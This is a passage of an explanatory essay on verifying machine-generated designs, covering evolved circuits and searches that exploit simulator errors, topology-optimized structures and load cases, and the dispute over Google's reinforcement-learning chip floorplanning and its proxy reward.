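The radio was easy to spot because it was not an oscillator, but some of the real oscillators had dependencies that were harder to notice. A few worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again when the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, but not if the computer set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because it gave current a path to ground.

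### Searches that exploit a simulator's errors

These circuits used real physical effects, even if they existed only on one chip or in one room. When a simulator scores the designs, a search can settle on effects that exist only in the software. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of this.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. It produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers. This made him suspicious, and when he found no bug in the search, he looked at the simulator. The winning programs created forces so large that the number storing them rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer goes from 99,999 to 00,000. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the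 pilot, and the programs earned a perfect score.

Nick Cheney and colleagues were evolving soft robots to move across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, whose undersides could sink into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them upwards, and the repeated pushes added energy with no physical source, which made the robots vibrate and drift along quickly. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, increased the damping on contact with the ground, and changed how the program calculated the time step.

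Fixing one flaw in a simulator may leave others. William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of the forces between atoms that the physicists had vetted well. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

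These cases are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues chose 32 of the most striking stories from 90 submissions. But the mechanism is general, since a search keeps whatever raises the score, whether that is an effect the engineer had in mind, a stray charge or an arithmetic error. Errors like Feldt's come to light when someone builds the design or looks at it closely. Effects like Thompson's are harder to catch because the design passes its physical test, and the problem appears only when conditions change.

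### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is to forbid the unusual effects. Conventional digital design allows feedback only at set moments, usually the ticks of a clock, so that every gate has time to settle at 0 or 1 and small differences between chips don't matter. But these restrictions make circuits less efficient. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would need, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make circuits easier to understand, but note that constraints also remove any advantage of unconventional designs.

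The other remedy is to vary the test, as the designers of NASA's antenna did, so that designs relying on one set of conditions score badly. For his circuit, Thompson proposed using about ten chips from different batches, holding them at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring every candidate on all of them. He thought this could make general solutions easier to find than specialized ones, but he did not promise success, because nobody can test every combination of conditions.

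Testing each candidate on ten chips in turn, even at one temperature each, would have stretched Thompson's two weeks to about five months. Testing it on all ten at once avoids the delay but ties up ten chips for each candidate. Testing a different candidate on each chip would be faster, but the scores might not be comparable. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same simple hand-made oscillator onto four modern chips of one model and measured frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of nearly 6 per cent. Loading a candidate took about 3.5 seconds, which they call by far the most limiting obstacle in such experiments. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a successful repeat of Thompson's tone experiment on a chip from the same family as those four.

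The clearest evidence that varied tests work comes from *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, by Garvie, Flascher and colleagues. They evolved circuits on a chip of configurable transistors to steer a small robot around obstacles. When they scored candidates on only the top half of the chip, the circuits worked there and failed on the bottom half in all ten runs. Choosing a half at random for each trial produced circuits that worked on both halves in all ten runs. In the runs they describe in detail, this took about 500 generations instead of 300.

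The same group added noise to the simulated robot's motors and sensors, at levels measured on the real one. In three tasks, the controllers achieved between 93 and 96 per cent of their simulated scores in the real world. For a separate circuit that recognized spoken words, the researchers tested each candidate between 3 and 25 times, until they had a reliable average. Some circuits improved with each repetition, probably because charge was building up on the chip, and their scores collapsed when a new candidate discharged it. The researchers dealt with this by loading random configurations between tests.

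That fix came after they had noticed the problem, a limitation all these methods share. People can vary temperature, voltage and location because they already suspect that these matter, but few would think to vary whether a soldering iron is plugged in. Garvie and colleagues could not even test variation between chips, because they had only one.

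## Topology-optimized structures

Designers of load-bearing parts have an advantage over designers of evolved circuits, because they know that forces matter and must list them before a computer can shape anything. In *topology optimization*, a computer uses this list, a region of space and a limit on material to calculate where the material should go. The resulting parts often look like bones or branches, and their safety depends heavily on which forces the designers listed.

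### The density method

The most common version works on a finite element mesh of thousands of small blocks and gives each block *e* a density ρₑ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then looks for the densities that make the part as stiff as possible. It measures stiffness by *compliance*, the work the loads do as the part gives way under them, so a stiff part has low compliance. *Neural topology optimization* (2024) sets out the standard problem, which in its simplest form is:

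minimize c = FᵀU

subject to KU = F, Σ vₑρₑ ≤ V₀ and 0 ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1

*F* lists the forces on the part, *U* lists the displacements they cause, and *K* is the stiffness matrix that relates the two. The volume of block *e* is *v*ₑ, and *V*₀ is the most material the designer allows. (A load that builds up gradually does only half the work FᵀU, but the factor of two does not change which design is best.)

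A workshop cannot make a half-dense block, so the method makes such blocks poor value. In a scheme called SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization), the stiffness of a block is

Eₑ = Eₘᵢₙ + ρₑᵖ (E₀ − Eₘᵢₙ)

where *E*₀ is the stiffness of the solid material and *E*ₘᵢₙ is a tiny value that stops the calculation breaking down in empty regions. According to *PyTopo3D* (2025), a software package for three-dimensional problems, the power *p* is commonly 3. A half-dense block then uses half the material but supplies about an eighth of the stiffness, so it is usually better to fill one block and empty its neighbour.

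*A 55-line code for large-scale parallel topology optimization in 2D and 3D* (2020) shows how short the search loop can be. It starts with every block at the same density, for example 0.4 if the allowance is 40 per cent of the region. In each round it solves KU = F, then calculates how much the compliance would fall if a block had slightly more material:

−∂c/∂ρₑ = p ρₑᵖ⁻¹ (E₀ − Eₘᵢₙ) uₑᵀk₀uₑ

Here *u*ₑ contains the displacements of the block's corners and *k*₀ is the stiffness matrix of a solid block of unit stiffness, so the last factor measures how severely the loads strain the block. The program divides this benefit by λ*v*ₑ, where λ penalizes the use of material, to get a ratio *B*ₑ. It then multiplies each density by √*B*ₑ and adjusts λ until the total volume matches the allowance.

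No density may change by more than 0.2 in one round. Suppose three blocks each have a density of 0.4. One with *B* = 1.44 rises to 0.48. One with *B* = 4 would rise to 0.8 but stops at 0.6, and one with *B* = 0.09 would fall to 0.12 but stops at 0.2. When the densities settle, all partly filled blocks have *B* = 1, so a little extra material would help equally in any of them.

Like evolutionary searches, topology optimization can exploit errors in the simulator. Without a correction, the optimizer often produces checkerboards of full and empty blocks, because the finite element model overestimates their stiffness. Programmers prevent this with a filter that averages values over neighbouring blocks.

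The optimizer's output is a set of blocks. An engineer must choose the density above which a block counts as solid, then fit a smooth surface around the solid blocks. *Smooth geometry extraction from SIMP topology optimization* (2025) covers this process. The manufactured shape therefore differs slightly from the one the optimizer evaluated and needs its own analysis.

### One load case too few

Suppose a frame one metre tall has to support 10 kilonewtons at its top. The designer allows 100,000 cubic millimetres of steel (about 0.8 kilograms), which the optimizer can divide among three bars: an upright and two braces that slope down to the ground at 45 degrees on either side. Pins connect the bars to each other and to the ground.

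For a purely vertical load, steel in the upright is four times as effective as steel in the braces, so all the steel goes into the upright, which becomes a bar 10 millimetres square. The load moves down 0.5 millimetres, so the compliance is 10,000 newtons × 0.0005 metres, or 5 joules. But the upright can pivot on its bottom pin, so any sideways push topples it and the compliance for a sideways load is infinite. Fixing the base rigidly would help only a little, because the bar would still be 40,000 times stiffer vertically than sideways.

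Now add a second load case, a sideways push of 1 kilonewton acting on its own, and ask for the design with the smallest worst-case compliance. If *s* is the share of the steel in the braces, the compliances in joules are

vertical: 5 / (1 − 0.75s)

sideways: 0.2 / s

The best design makes them equal, at 5.15 joules each, when *s* = 0.039. Moving 3.9 per cent of the steel into braces raises vertical compliance by 3 per cent and removes the defect.

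The new design still isn't safe. Each brace has a cross-section of 1.4 square millimetres, and the sideways load alone would stress it to more than 500 megapascals, twice the yield strength of ordinary structural steel. Compliance does not measure stress, so the designer has to limit stress separately or check it afterwards.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1997), in *Robust Truss Topology Design via Semidefinite Programming*, found the same defect in trusses optimized for a single set of forces. In their first example, which has six joints, two of them fixed, the best truss has five bars and a compliance of 16.000 (in arbitrary units). But one bar can swing freely about its end, so an arbitrarily small force in the wrong direction gives infinite compliance. In a larger example, a bracket chosen from 2,040 possible bars has a compliance of 1.00 under its design load. A force 0.5 per cent as large,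 applied at a badly placed joint, gives a compliance of more than 8.4. Since compliance grows with the square of the force, that joint is over 300,000 times more flexible than the loaded one.

Adding a few more load cases helps only if the engineer guesses the right ones. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski instead protect the truss against a continuous set of loads, an ellipsoid that contains the design load and every smaller force up to a chosen size at the joints that matter. If the columns of a matrix *Q* are the ellipsoid's half-axes and *A* is the truss's stiffness matrix, the worst compliance over the whole set is at most τ exactly when

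xᵀAx ≥ xᵀQQᵀx / τ for every displacement x

This turns infinitely many load cases into one condition on a matrix, which standard algorithms can handle. For the six-joint truss, when the extra forces are a tenth the size of the design load, the solution adds three thin bars containing 3.5 per cent of the material. The worst compliance is now 17.400, and the compliance under the design load is 16.148, 0.9 per cent above the original.

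Robustness sometimes reduces performance more than this. For pyramid-shaped trusses that had to withstand several alternative loads, the robust designs did worse on those loads by 9, 29 and 56 per cent, depending on the number of sides, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it difficult to say which kind of design was better. The engineer also has to decide how large to assume the unexpected forces could be.

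### Buckling and small imperfections

The frame with braces is also vulnerable to buckling, in which a slender bar under compression bows sideways and can collapse long before the steel yields. A bar with pinned ends buckles at a load of π²EI/L², where *E* is the steel's stiffness, *I* measures how well the cross-section resists bending, and *L* is the length. For the upright this is about 1.6 kilonewtons, a sixth of the load it is supposed to carry. The compliance calculation does not predict buckling because it assumes that displacements stay small and proportional to the load.

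Adding a buckling limit fixes the obvious error but leads to a subtler one, which engineers knew about long before topology optimization. In 1945 Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, showed in his doctoral thesis that tiny imperfections of shape can greatly reduce the load at which some structures buckle. For one common type, the load a real structure can carry is approximately

λₘₐₓ = λ_b (1 − S θ₀^(2/3))

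where λ_b is the buckling load of the perfect structure, θ₀ is the size of the imperfection and *S* is the structure's sensitivity to it. Because of the power of 2/3, making the imperfection a thousand times smaller reduces the loss of strength only a hundredfold.

An optimizer tends to remove spare material until several kinds of failure occur at the same load, which can make the structure less stable when it buckles. *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints* (Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala, 2016) cites a 1973 book by J. M. T. Thompson and Giles Hunt for this warning. Thompson, a British engineer, was among those who raised it. In stiffened plates, for example, two forms of buckling can interact. If they occur at very different loads, the plate stays stable after it starts to buckle, but if the loads nearly coincide, it becomes highly unstable.

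Kouhia and colleagues illustrate what they call naive optimization with a square column whose width and steel strength are chosen so that it would buckle and crush at exactly the design load. If the column is 20 times as tall as it is wide and leans by one part in a thousand, the simpler of their two equations predicts that it can carry at most about 80 per cent of that load. For a column only 10 times as tall as it is wide, the figure is about 86 per cent. When they included sensitivity to imperfections in the score, the optimum was a stockier column made of the weakest steel allowed. The percentages are rough because the model has only one moving part.

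A modern remedy resembles the one used for NASA's antenna, whose candidate shapes were scored with random errors in their bends. In *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties*, Liu, Xiao and Cirak (2025) add random errors to a truss's shape, calculate the buckling load for each version, and optimize a weighted combination of the average load and its scatter. For a star-shaped dome, including scatter in the optimization halved the scatter but also reduced the average buckling load by 35 per cent.

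Whether that is a good exchange depends on how large the scatter was. A builder who cares about a load three standard deviations below the average gains only if the original dome's standard deviation was more than about 23 per cent of its average. Liu and colleagues can shift the balance by changing the weight, which somebody has to choose. They also assume that individual bars do not buckle, so their method would have missed the fault in the upright.

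### The GE bracket

In June 2013 General Electric asked the public to redesign a titanium bracket for a jet engine. *GE jet engine bracket challenge*, the contest page on the engineering community site GrabCAD, listed four loads: 8,000 pounds upwards, 8,500 pounds horizontally, 9,500 pounds (about 42 kilonewtons) at 42 degrees from vertical, and a twisting load of 5,000 pound-inches. The new bracket had to fit inside the original's outline, and the lightest design that withstood the loads would win.

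Almost 700 people entered the GE bracket challenge. According to Carter, Erno and colleagues, in *The GE Aircraft Engine Bracket Challenge*, the judges ranked the entries by volume, then ran their own finite element analysis for each load, starting with the lightest entry, until ten had passed. Many light entries failed, and some entrants had clearly never analysed their designs.

GE printed the ten finalists from titanium powder and loaded them in a test machine. The judges checked the load-displacement curves for bends, which would show permanent deformation. The top three had none, but some of the others did. According to GrabCAD's *And the winners are*, one of the ten failed outright. All ten had passed the simulation, so the rig tests found problems it had missed.

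GrabCAD gives the weight of the original bracket as 2,033 grams and that of the winning design as 327, a reduction of 84 per cent. Carter and colleagues put the original at about 1.8 kilograms and the reduction at 80 per cent, but they also say the new bracket would save 1.7 kilograms per engine, which fits GrabCAD's figures better.

The contest left a lot unchecked. An entry passed if its calculated stress was no higher than the titanium's yield strength, with no margin. According to GrabCAD, the bracket supports the engine during handling and stays on in flight, where it would vibrate, but no load case covered vibration. The rules set the service temperature at 75 °F (24 °C). The organizers also promised in the rules to consider load at failure and long-term durability, but Carter and colleagues report no results for either. They discuss the savings the bracket would bring and report neither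 certification nor flight, so it counts as a demonstrator.

### NASA's "evolved structures"

Ryan McClelland, an engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, designs brackets and frames for scientific instruments with commercial generative design software, which applies similar methods. Goddard calls the parts evolved structures. McClelland (2022) describes a process that encodes the requirements, including NASA standards, in the software and can produce a part ready for manufacture in as little as two hours. The process represents the shaking of launch as steady forces, called quasi-static loads.

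NASA's *Generative Design* reports weight savings of up to two-thirds. It also quotes McClelland, who developed the process, as saying that the parts' stress factors are almost ten times lower than those of parts designed by a human expert. He is judging his own process, but lower stress is plausible because an optimizer that spreads strain evenly tends to avoid the sharp corners where stress concentrates. NASA checks the parts again with its standard analysis software, and a NASA presentation lists the method as "demonstrated by test".

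One example is an aluminium scaffold for the back of EXCITE, a telescope carried by a balloon. NASA says its curved, criss-crossing members resist large off-centre forces, and that a test flight was planned for as early as autumn 2023. McClelland (2024) says the Dragonfly mission to Saturn's moon Titan and the Mars Sample Return mission also planned to use evolved structures. When DEVELOP3D published *Text to spaceship*, the method had over 60 applications, and McClelland said each new use helped reveal complications nobody had thought of at first.

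### What certification asks

An airliner part has to meet many more conditions than the GE contest set. Under Part 25, the US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for large aeroplanes, the structure must carry the *limit load*, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry the *ultimate load*, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for three seconds without failing. If the bracket's 9,500 pounds were a limit load, the ultimate load would be 14,250 pounds. The manufacturer must also show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operating life. The European rules are very similar.

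None of this depends on whether a person or software produced the shape, but the shape makes some of it harder. A part designed with only the material needed for the listed loads has little spare strength if it cracks. Its curved members can also hide surfaces from an inspector.

Part 25 also requires strength values based on enough tests to be statistically reliable, and a manufacturing process that consistently produces sound parts. The strength of a titanium bar is known before a bracket is cut from it, but a printer makes the metal and the shape together, so tiny pores and unmelted powder can vary between machines and within a part. Fatigue cracks can start at these defects or on the rough printed surface. NASA's 2021 standard for additively manufactured spaceflight hardware, NASA-STD-6030, therefore requires a qualified process, test specimens printed with the parts, and a production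 plan for each part, with stricter rules for parts whose failure would do more harm.

GE did part of this by printing tension specimens beside the brackets and measuring the yield strength that the rules had assumed. Goddard can often avoid the problem because ordinary machine shops can mill its parts from solid metal. McClelland wrote in 2022 that validation technology for metal printing was still developing and that unexpected failures during printing were common.

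### Are these designs opaque?

An engineer can usually follow a load through a topology-optimized part, see which members are in tension and which in compression, and work out which load case each one serves. The shapes can still look strange, and Digital Engineering 24/7 reports that some users call them "alien geometry". Arie Kurniawan, who won the GE contest, gave GE a brief rationale for his design, saying that an H-beam had inspired it because an H-beam can carry both vertical and horizontal loads.

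McClelland says that right answers look right and wrong ones look wrong, and that the software on its own sometimes makes structures too thin. Checking a design by eye is useful because thin members are the ones likely to buckle. An engineer looking at Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's five-bar truss would also see that one bar can swing freely, and could infer which load case was missing. Looking is much less reliable for judging quantities, and nobody can see, for example, that a one-millimetre lean has made a column 20 per cent weaker.

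When an engineer cannot tell by looking why a member is there, they can remove it from the model and repeat the analysis to see which load case required it. Independent software can check the whole calculation. Thompson and Layzell could not test their evolved circuit this way because no simulation reproduced its behaviour.

The same checks work on shapes generated by a trained network. *Diffusion Transformers with Hybrid Conditioning for Structural Optimization* (2026) and *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization* (2026) both apply transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to the compliance problem. Such a network can generate a shape without the usual rounds of analysis, but its output may have material that is more useful in some places than others, or even disconnected bars. A single finite element analysis gives the compliance and the value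 of *B* for every block, and a few more rounds of the ordinary loop can improve a poor shape. Anyone who has the shape and the loads can run these checks, just as anyone could re-analyse the wing spar whose geometry came from AI-written code.

Some of the rationale is still missing. The loop finds a *local* minimum, a design that no small change improves, and a different mesh, filter or starting point can lead to another layout that performs about as well. An engineer can explain what a strut does and why it is roughly that thick, but may be unable to say why there are five struts instead of six, except that the program stopped there.

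## Chip floorplans placed by reinforcement learning

In 2021, researchers at Google published a reinforcement learning method that arranges the largest parts of a computer chip. Checking a layout can take days, so a program that compares thousands of them has to use a much rougher estimate of their quality. Google has since used its layouts in several generations of chips, but researchers still disagree about whether the method beats older ones.

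### Why position matters

Designers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, each with its own job, such as controlling memory. A block contains two main kinds of component. *Standard cells* are tiny logic gates, and a large block can have millions of them. *Macros* are much bigger ready-made components, mostly memory arrays. The *netlist* records which components connect to each other. *Floorplanning* means deciding where the macros go, and the standard cells and wires then have to fit around them.

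Each signal in a chip has to get through its gates and wires before the next tick of the chip's clock. If the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds and a signal needs 1,100, its path has a *slack* of −100 picoseconds, and the chip can give wrong answers at that speed. Engineers report the *worst negative slack*, which is the most negative slack on any path, and the *total negative slack*, which is the sum of all the negative slacks. If three signals are late by 100, 40 and 10 picoseconds, the worst negative slack is −100 picoseconds and the total is −150.

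Badly placed macros lengthen the wires, which delays signals. Longer wires also take more energy to charge and often need extra gates to boost the signal, which use more area and power. Each part of the chip has room for a limited number of wires, so crowding forces some of them to take detours.

Nobody knows a wire's exact route until the layout is nearly finished, so placement programs estimate its length. For a group of connected points, the usual estimate is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that encloses them:

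HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

For example, points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6) give 3 + 5 = 8. Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, writes in *The False Dawn* (2023) that the sum of these estimates matches the final wire length reasonably well.

### How the program places macros

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) reports that, before automation, engineers spent months adjusting a floorplan by hand and waited up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate each attempt.

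Their program starts by grouping the standard cells into clusters. It then treats the block as a graph, with a node for each macro or cluster and an edge wherever two of them connect. A neural network gives each node a list of numbers describing its type, size, position and connections, and updates the lists repeatedly. If *v*ᵢ is the list for node *i*, *e*ᵢⱼ the list for the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, and *w*ᵢⱼ a learned weight, each update is

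eᵢⱼ = f(vᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ)

vᵢ = the average of eᵢⱼ over all neighbours j

where *f* is a small trained network. After one update, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, and after several it also reflects components farther away. The team first trained this part on 10,000 finished layouts, teaching it to predict their scores.

A further network uses these lists to place the macros one at a time on a grid. For each macro it gives every square of the grid a probability, after ruling out squares that would break a limit on density or overlap a blocked area. Once all the macros are down, a simpler method places the clusters of standard cells by treating the connections as springs. Only then does the program receive its reward:

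R = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

Congestion is an estimate of how crowded the wiring will be, and density is a penalty for areas too full of components. Every move before the last earns zero, so the program needs many complete attempts to learn which moves tend to lead to good scores. 1,000 clusters can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 squares in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways.

The reward does not measure timing, because that would require a far slower calculation. According to a slide from ISPD, a conference on chip layout, one round of the learning loop takes about a second, while a run of commercial layout software takes four to eight hours. If each round took four hours, 25,000 rounds would take more than 11 years.

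The program can also be trained on other blocks before it is given a new one, which is called *pre-training*. For their main results, Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained the network on 20 blocks for 48 hours. They then trained it for up to six hours on the block they wanted to lay out, using 16 graphics processors (GPUs). Commercial software placed the individual standard cells.

Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the learned layouts with layouts by human designers and by RePlAce, an academic placement program, on five blocks of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip for AI. The learned layouts had the smallest worst negative slack on all five blocks, but their total negative slack was smaller than the human designers' on only two. On one block, the learned layout used 16 per cent less area and 12 per cent less power than the human one, but its total negative slack was 170 nanoseconds,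 compared with 98 for the human layout. They described the learned layouts as superior or comparable to human ones in all key metrics, and reported that some had gone into a TPU's final design.

### Sign-off

Before a factory makes a chip, the design has to pass *sign-off*, a set of final checks that is the same whether a person or a program placed the parts. The checks are strict because making the first chips is slow and expensive, and the wiring is hard to change afterwards.

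*Static timing analysis* adds up the delays along every path between the chip's storage elements, without running any particular program. It repeats this for several combinations of temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variation, and checks that signals arrive neither too late nor too early. It calculates the delays from the finished layout, so they account for each wire's resistance and its capacitance to neighboring wires.

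*Design rule checking* compares the drawn shapes with the factory's rules on widths and spacing. *Layout-versus-schematic* checking works out which circuit the shapes would form and compares it with the netlist. Power analysis checks for places where the supply voltage would sag or heavy current would gradually wear out a wire. Engineers can also prove that the final gates compute the same function as the original ones.

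Timing analysis covers every path under all the conditions the engineers choose, which the short tests on Thompson's evolved circuit could not do. Sign-off still depends on accurate models and well-chosen conditions, and it cannot show that the original netlist was what people wanted.

### The replication and the reply

Google released code for the method, which it later named AlphaChip, in January 2022. A group at the University of California, San Diego, led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, compared the released code with human designers, a commercial placement program from Cadence, and *simulated annealing*, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a dead end. In the group's first paper, in 2023, both annealing and the Cadence program did better than Google's method. According to *Updates Spark Uproar* in Communications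 of the ACM, Markov used the group's work to put the running times at 32 hours for Google's method, 12.5 hours for annealing and three minutes for Cadence.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) objected in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had not run the method as published. They said the group had skipped pre-training, and compared this to judging the Go-playing program AlphaGo by a version that had never seen a game. They said that on Ariane, a small open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six. They also said the group had used 26 programs to collect training experience where Google used 512, had used 8 GPUs where Google used 16, and had stopped some training runs too early.

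Goldie and colleagues' last major objection was that the test cases used 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's blocks used technology below 7 nanometres. Below 7 nanometres, factories often print a layer in several passes, which causes wiring congestion at lower densities. They therefore thought that the weights in the reward might need adjusting for older technologies.

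Markov argues, in a critique published the same month as *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), that the original comparison favoured Google's method. The six-hour figure left out 48 hours of pre-training. The human designers' qualifications and effort were undocumented, the annealing program was weak, and the team ran RePlAce on clusters of cells, although its makers intended it for individual cells. Markov also criticizes the coarse grid, which spreads small macros apart. On one old public test circuit, the learned layout needed 44.1 units of wire, compared with 27.5 for RePlAce's. He defends using old circuits by arguing that HPWL scales with chip size, so a method that loses on one technology should lose on another. This is a good argument about wire length, but it does not answer the point about congestion.

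The San Diego group then repeated its study with changes aimed at these objections. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), which a journal accepted in December 2025, reports the results. The group used Google's pre-trained network, 256 experience collectors, twice the recommended number of training rounds, and new 7-nanometre test cases. They kept 8 GPUs because a later Google paper recommended that setup.

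The tests covered three processor designs in three technologies, for nine cases in total. The pre-trained AlphaChip had better total negative slack than annealing in six cases, but annealing used less wire in seven and scored better on AlphaChip's own proxy measure in six. Cadence's program used the least wire in eight cases. On the two larger designs, human experts did better overall than AlphaChip in five of six cases. On one of these designs, BlackParrot, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, while annealing used about 900 and Cadence's program fewer than three. These figures count a GPU as ten ordinary processors.

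On Ariane, pre-trained networks took about as long to reach a good layout as networks trained from scratch, unlike in Google's results. But on a 532-macro design made of four copies of Ariane, pre-trained networks succeeded, while training from scratch failed in three attempts. Annealing's layout still used 12 per cent less wire than the better pre-trained network's, and took 10 hours rather than 189.

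The first San Diego paper found that wire length was up to 10 per cent shorter when Google's method grouped the cells using a rough starting layout from commercial software. Goldie and colleagues said this starting layout made no difference. Using a newer version of the code and a different test case, Cheng and colleagues now find that it has little effect, which is closer to Google's position.

Goldie and colleagues now recommend placing standard cells with a newer program, DREAMPlace, instead of the spring method. Cheng and colleagues left this change out of the main results of their updated study because they wanted to evaluate the method as published in 2021. They also saw runs with identical settings succeed once and fail the next time, and did not find the cause.

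### What was never released

Google has not released the TPU blocks used in its main results or its pre-training data. It supplies the proxy calculation and the spring method only as compiled programs, and Markov notes that the code for its annealing baseline is also missing. Goldie and colleagues call the method fully open-source because anyone can read and run all of the learning code. Without the blocks, nobody outside Google can check the 2021 results, and Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by others as of November 2025.

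Goldie and colleagues make a similar complaint, saying they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the netlists behind its 45-nanometre results and never received them. Cheng and colleagues have since published the data and scripts for their new study, but report the 12-nanometre results only as ratios, to protect a factory's confidential information. They also admit that nobody can recreate the clusters from their first paper, because the clustering software gave different results each time.

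People on both sides have a stake in the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean developed AlphaChip, and Kahng helped create RePlAce. Markov was Kahng's doctoral student, and Goldie and colleagues say Markov helped write an unpublished critique inside Google and held a senior post at Synopsys, which sells competing software. A former Google employee also alleged misconduct in a lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and say the employee told an investigator that he had no evidence of fraud. Nature attached a warning to the 2021 paper in September 2023, then removed it a year later and published an addendum from the paper's authors.

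### How well the proxy predicts a good chip

Cheng and colleagues' results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220 macros, show how far the proxy can mislead. In the 45-nanometre version, ordered from the best proxy score to the worst, they are:

| Layout by | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Wire (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,013 | 11.2 |
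| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,487 | 64.0 |
| Cadence | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356 | 0.33 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | −1,203 | 56.8 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | −868 | 0.31 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | −322 | under 12 |

The proxy was misleading about speed too. The annealed layout had the best proxy score and the human expert's had the worst, but on timing their positions were reversed. The target clock speed was 769 megahertz, or one tick every 1.3 nanoseconds. Allowing for the worst negative slack, the annealed layout could run at about 654 megahertz and the human one at about 716. This is the most striking of the nine cases, but the human layout also had the worst score in the other two versions of BlackParrot, and the best timing in one of them.

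In a more systematic test, Cheng and colleagues took 30 fairly good layouts of Ariane and calculated the *Kendall rank correlation* between the proxy and each final measurement. This is the share of pairs of layouts that the two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. The layout with the better proxy score therefore had less wire in about 70 per cent of pairs, but better total slack in only about 55 per cent, hardly better than chance.

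Goldie and colleagues had criticized an earlier version of this test for using a single 45-nanometre design and leaving out layouts with poor proxy scores. They also noted that its correlations were mostly positive, if weak, and that machine learning often works with weak proxies. Leaving out poor layouts does tend to lower a correlation, because it removes the easiest comparisons. But a search program chooses its final answer from layouts that already score well, so its ability to rank those matters most. The new test uses 7-nanometre technology but still covers only one design.

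*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider test. Its benchmark, ChiPBench, contains 20 circuits, ranging from a few hundred standard cells to more than 850,000. Wang, Geng and colleagues ran six placement methods, including annealing, an evolutionary algorithm and two based on reinforcement learning, completed each layout with open-source software, and measured its speed, power and area. The proxies again correlated only weakly with these final measurements, and methods that scored best on a proxy could produce unsatisfactory chips. Google's method was not among the six. Only eight of the 20 circuits in the 2024 version contained any macros, so the benchmark is less informative about floorplanning than its size suggests.

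In the version of their paper published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) say that people often overlook regularity and dataflow, which strongly affect the final result. Regularity means arranging macros tidily, for example in aligned rows, and dataflow means the order in which data passes through them. A human designer can give both as reasons for a layout, but Google's reward includes neither, which may help explain why human experts could do well despite poor proxy scores.

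### Whether a chip is sound and whether the method is better

The two sides often use evidence about one question to answer another. According to Goldie and colleagues, Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next, 25 in the one after that, and 7 in its Axion processor. These chips went through the normal route to manufacture, so their use of AlphaChip layouts is good evidence that the method can produce sound ones. Their use does not show that another method would have done worse, since any layout that passes sign-off can go into a chip.

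Markov suggests that Google may have used its own inferior method on blocks that did not limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the layouts. They are probably right that a chip team would not accept a clearly worse layout to support a research paper. But only a comparison can show how much better the layouts were.

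In 2020, Google compared AlphaChip with commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked anonymous layouts of each block by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. This is Google's strongest evidence, because it does not rely on the proxy and the judges did not know which method had made which layout. However, Google published only the totals, and says its software licences prohibit public comparison with the commercial programs.

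Both sets of results could be right. Google tested its method on its own blocks, and successive TPUs probably have much in common, so pre-training may help more on those blocks than on public designs. Markov himself suggests that the method could be useful when one design is revised repeatedly. To settle the matter, both sides would need to run their best methods on the same blocks, including some like Google's.

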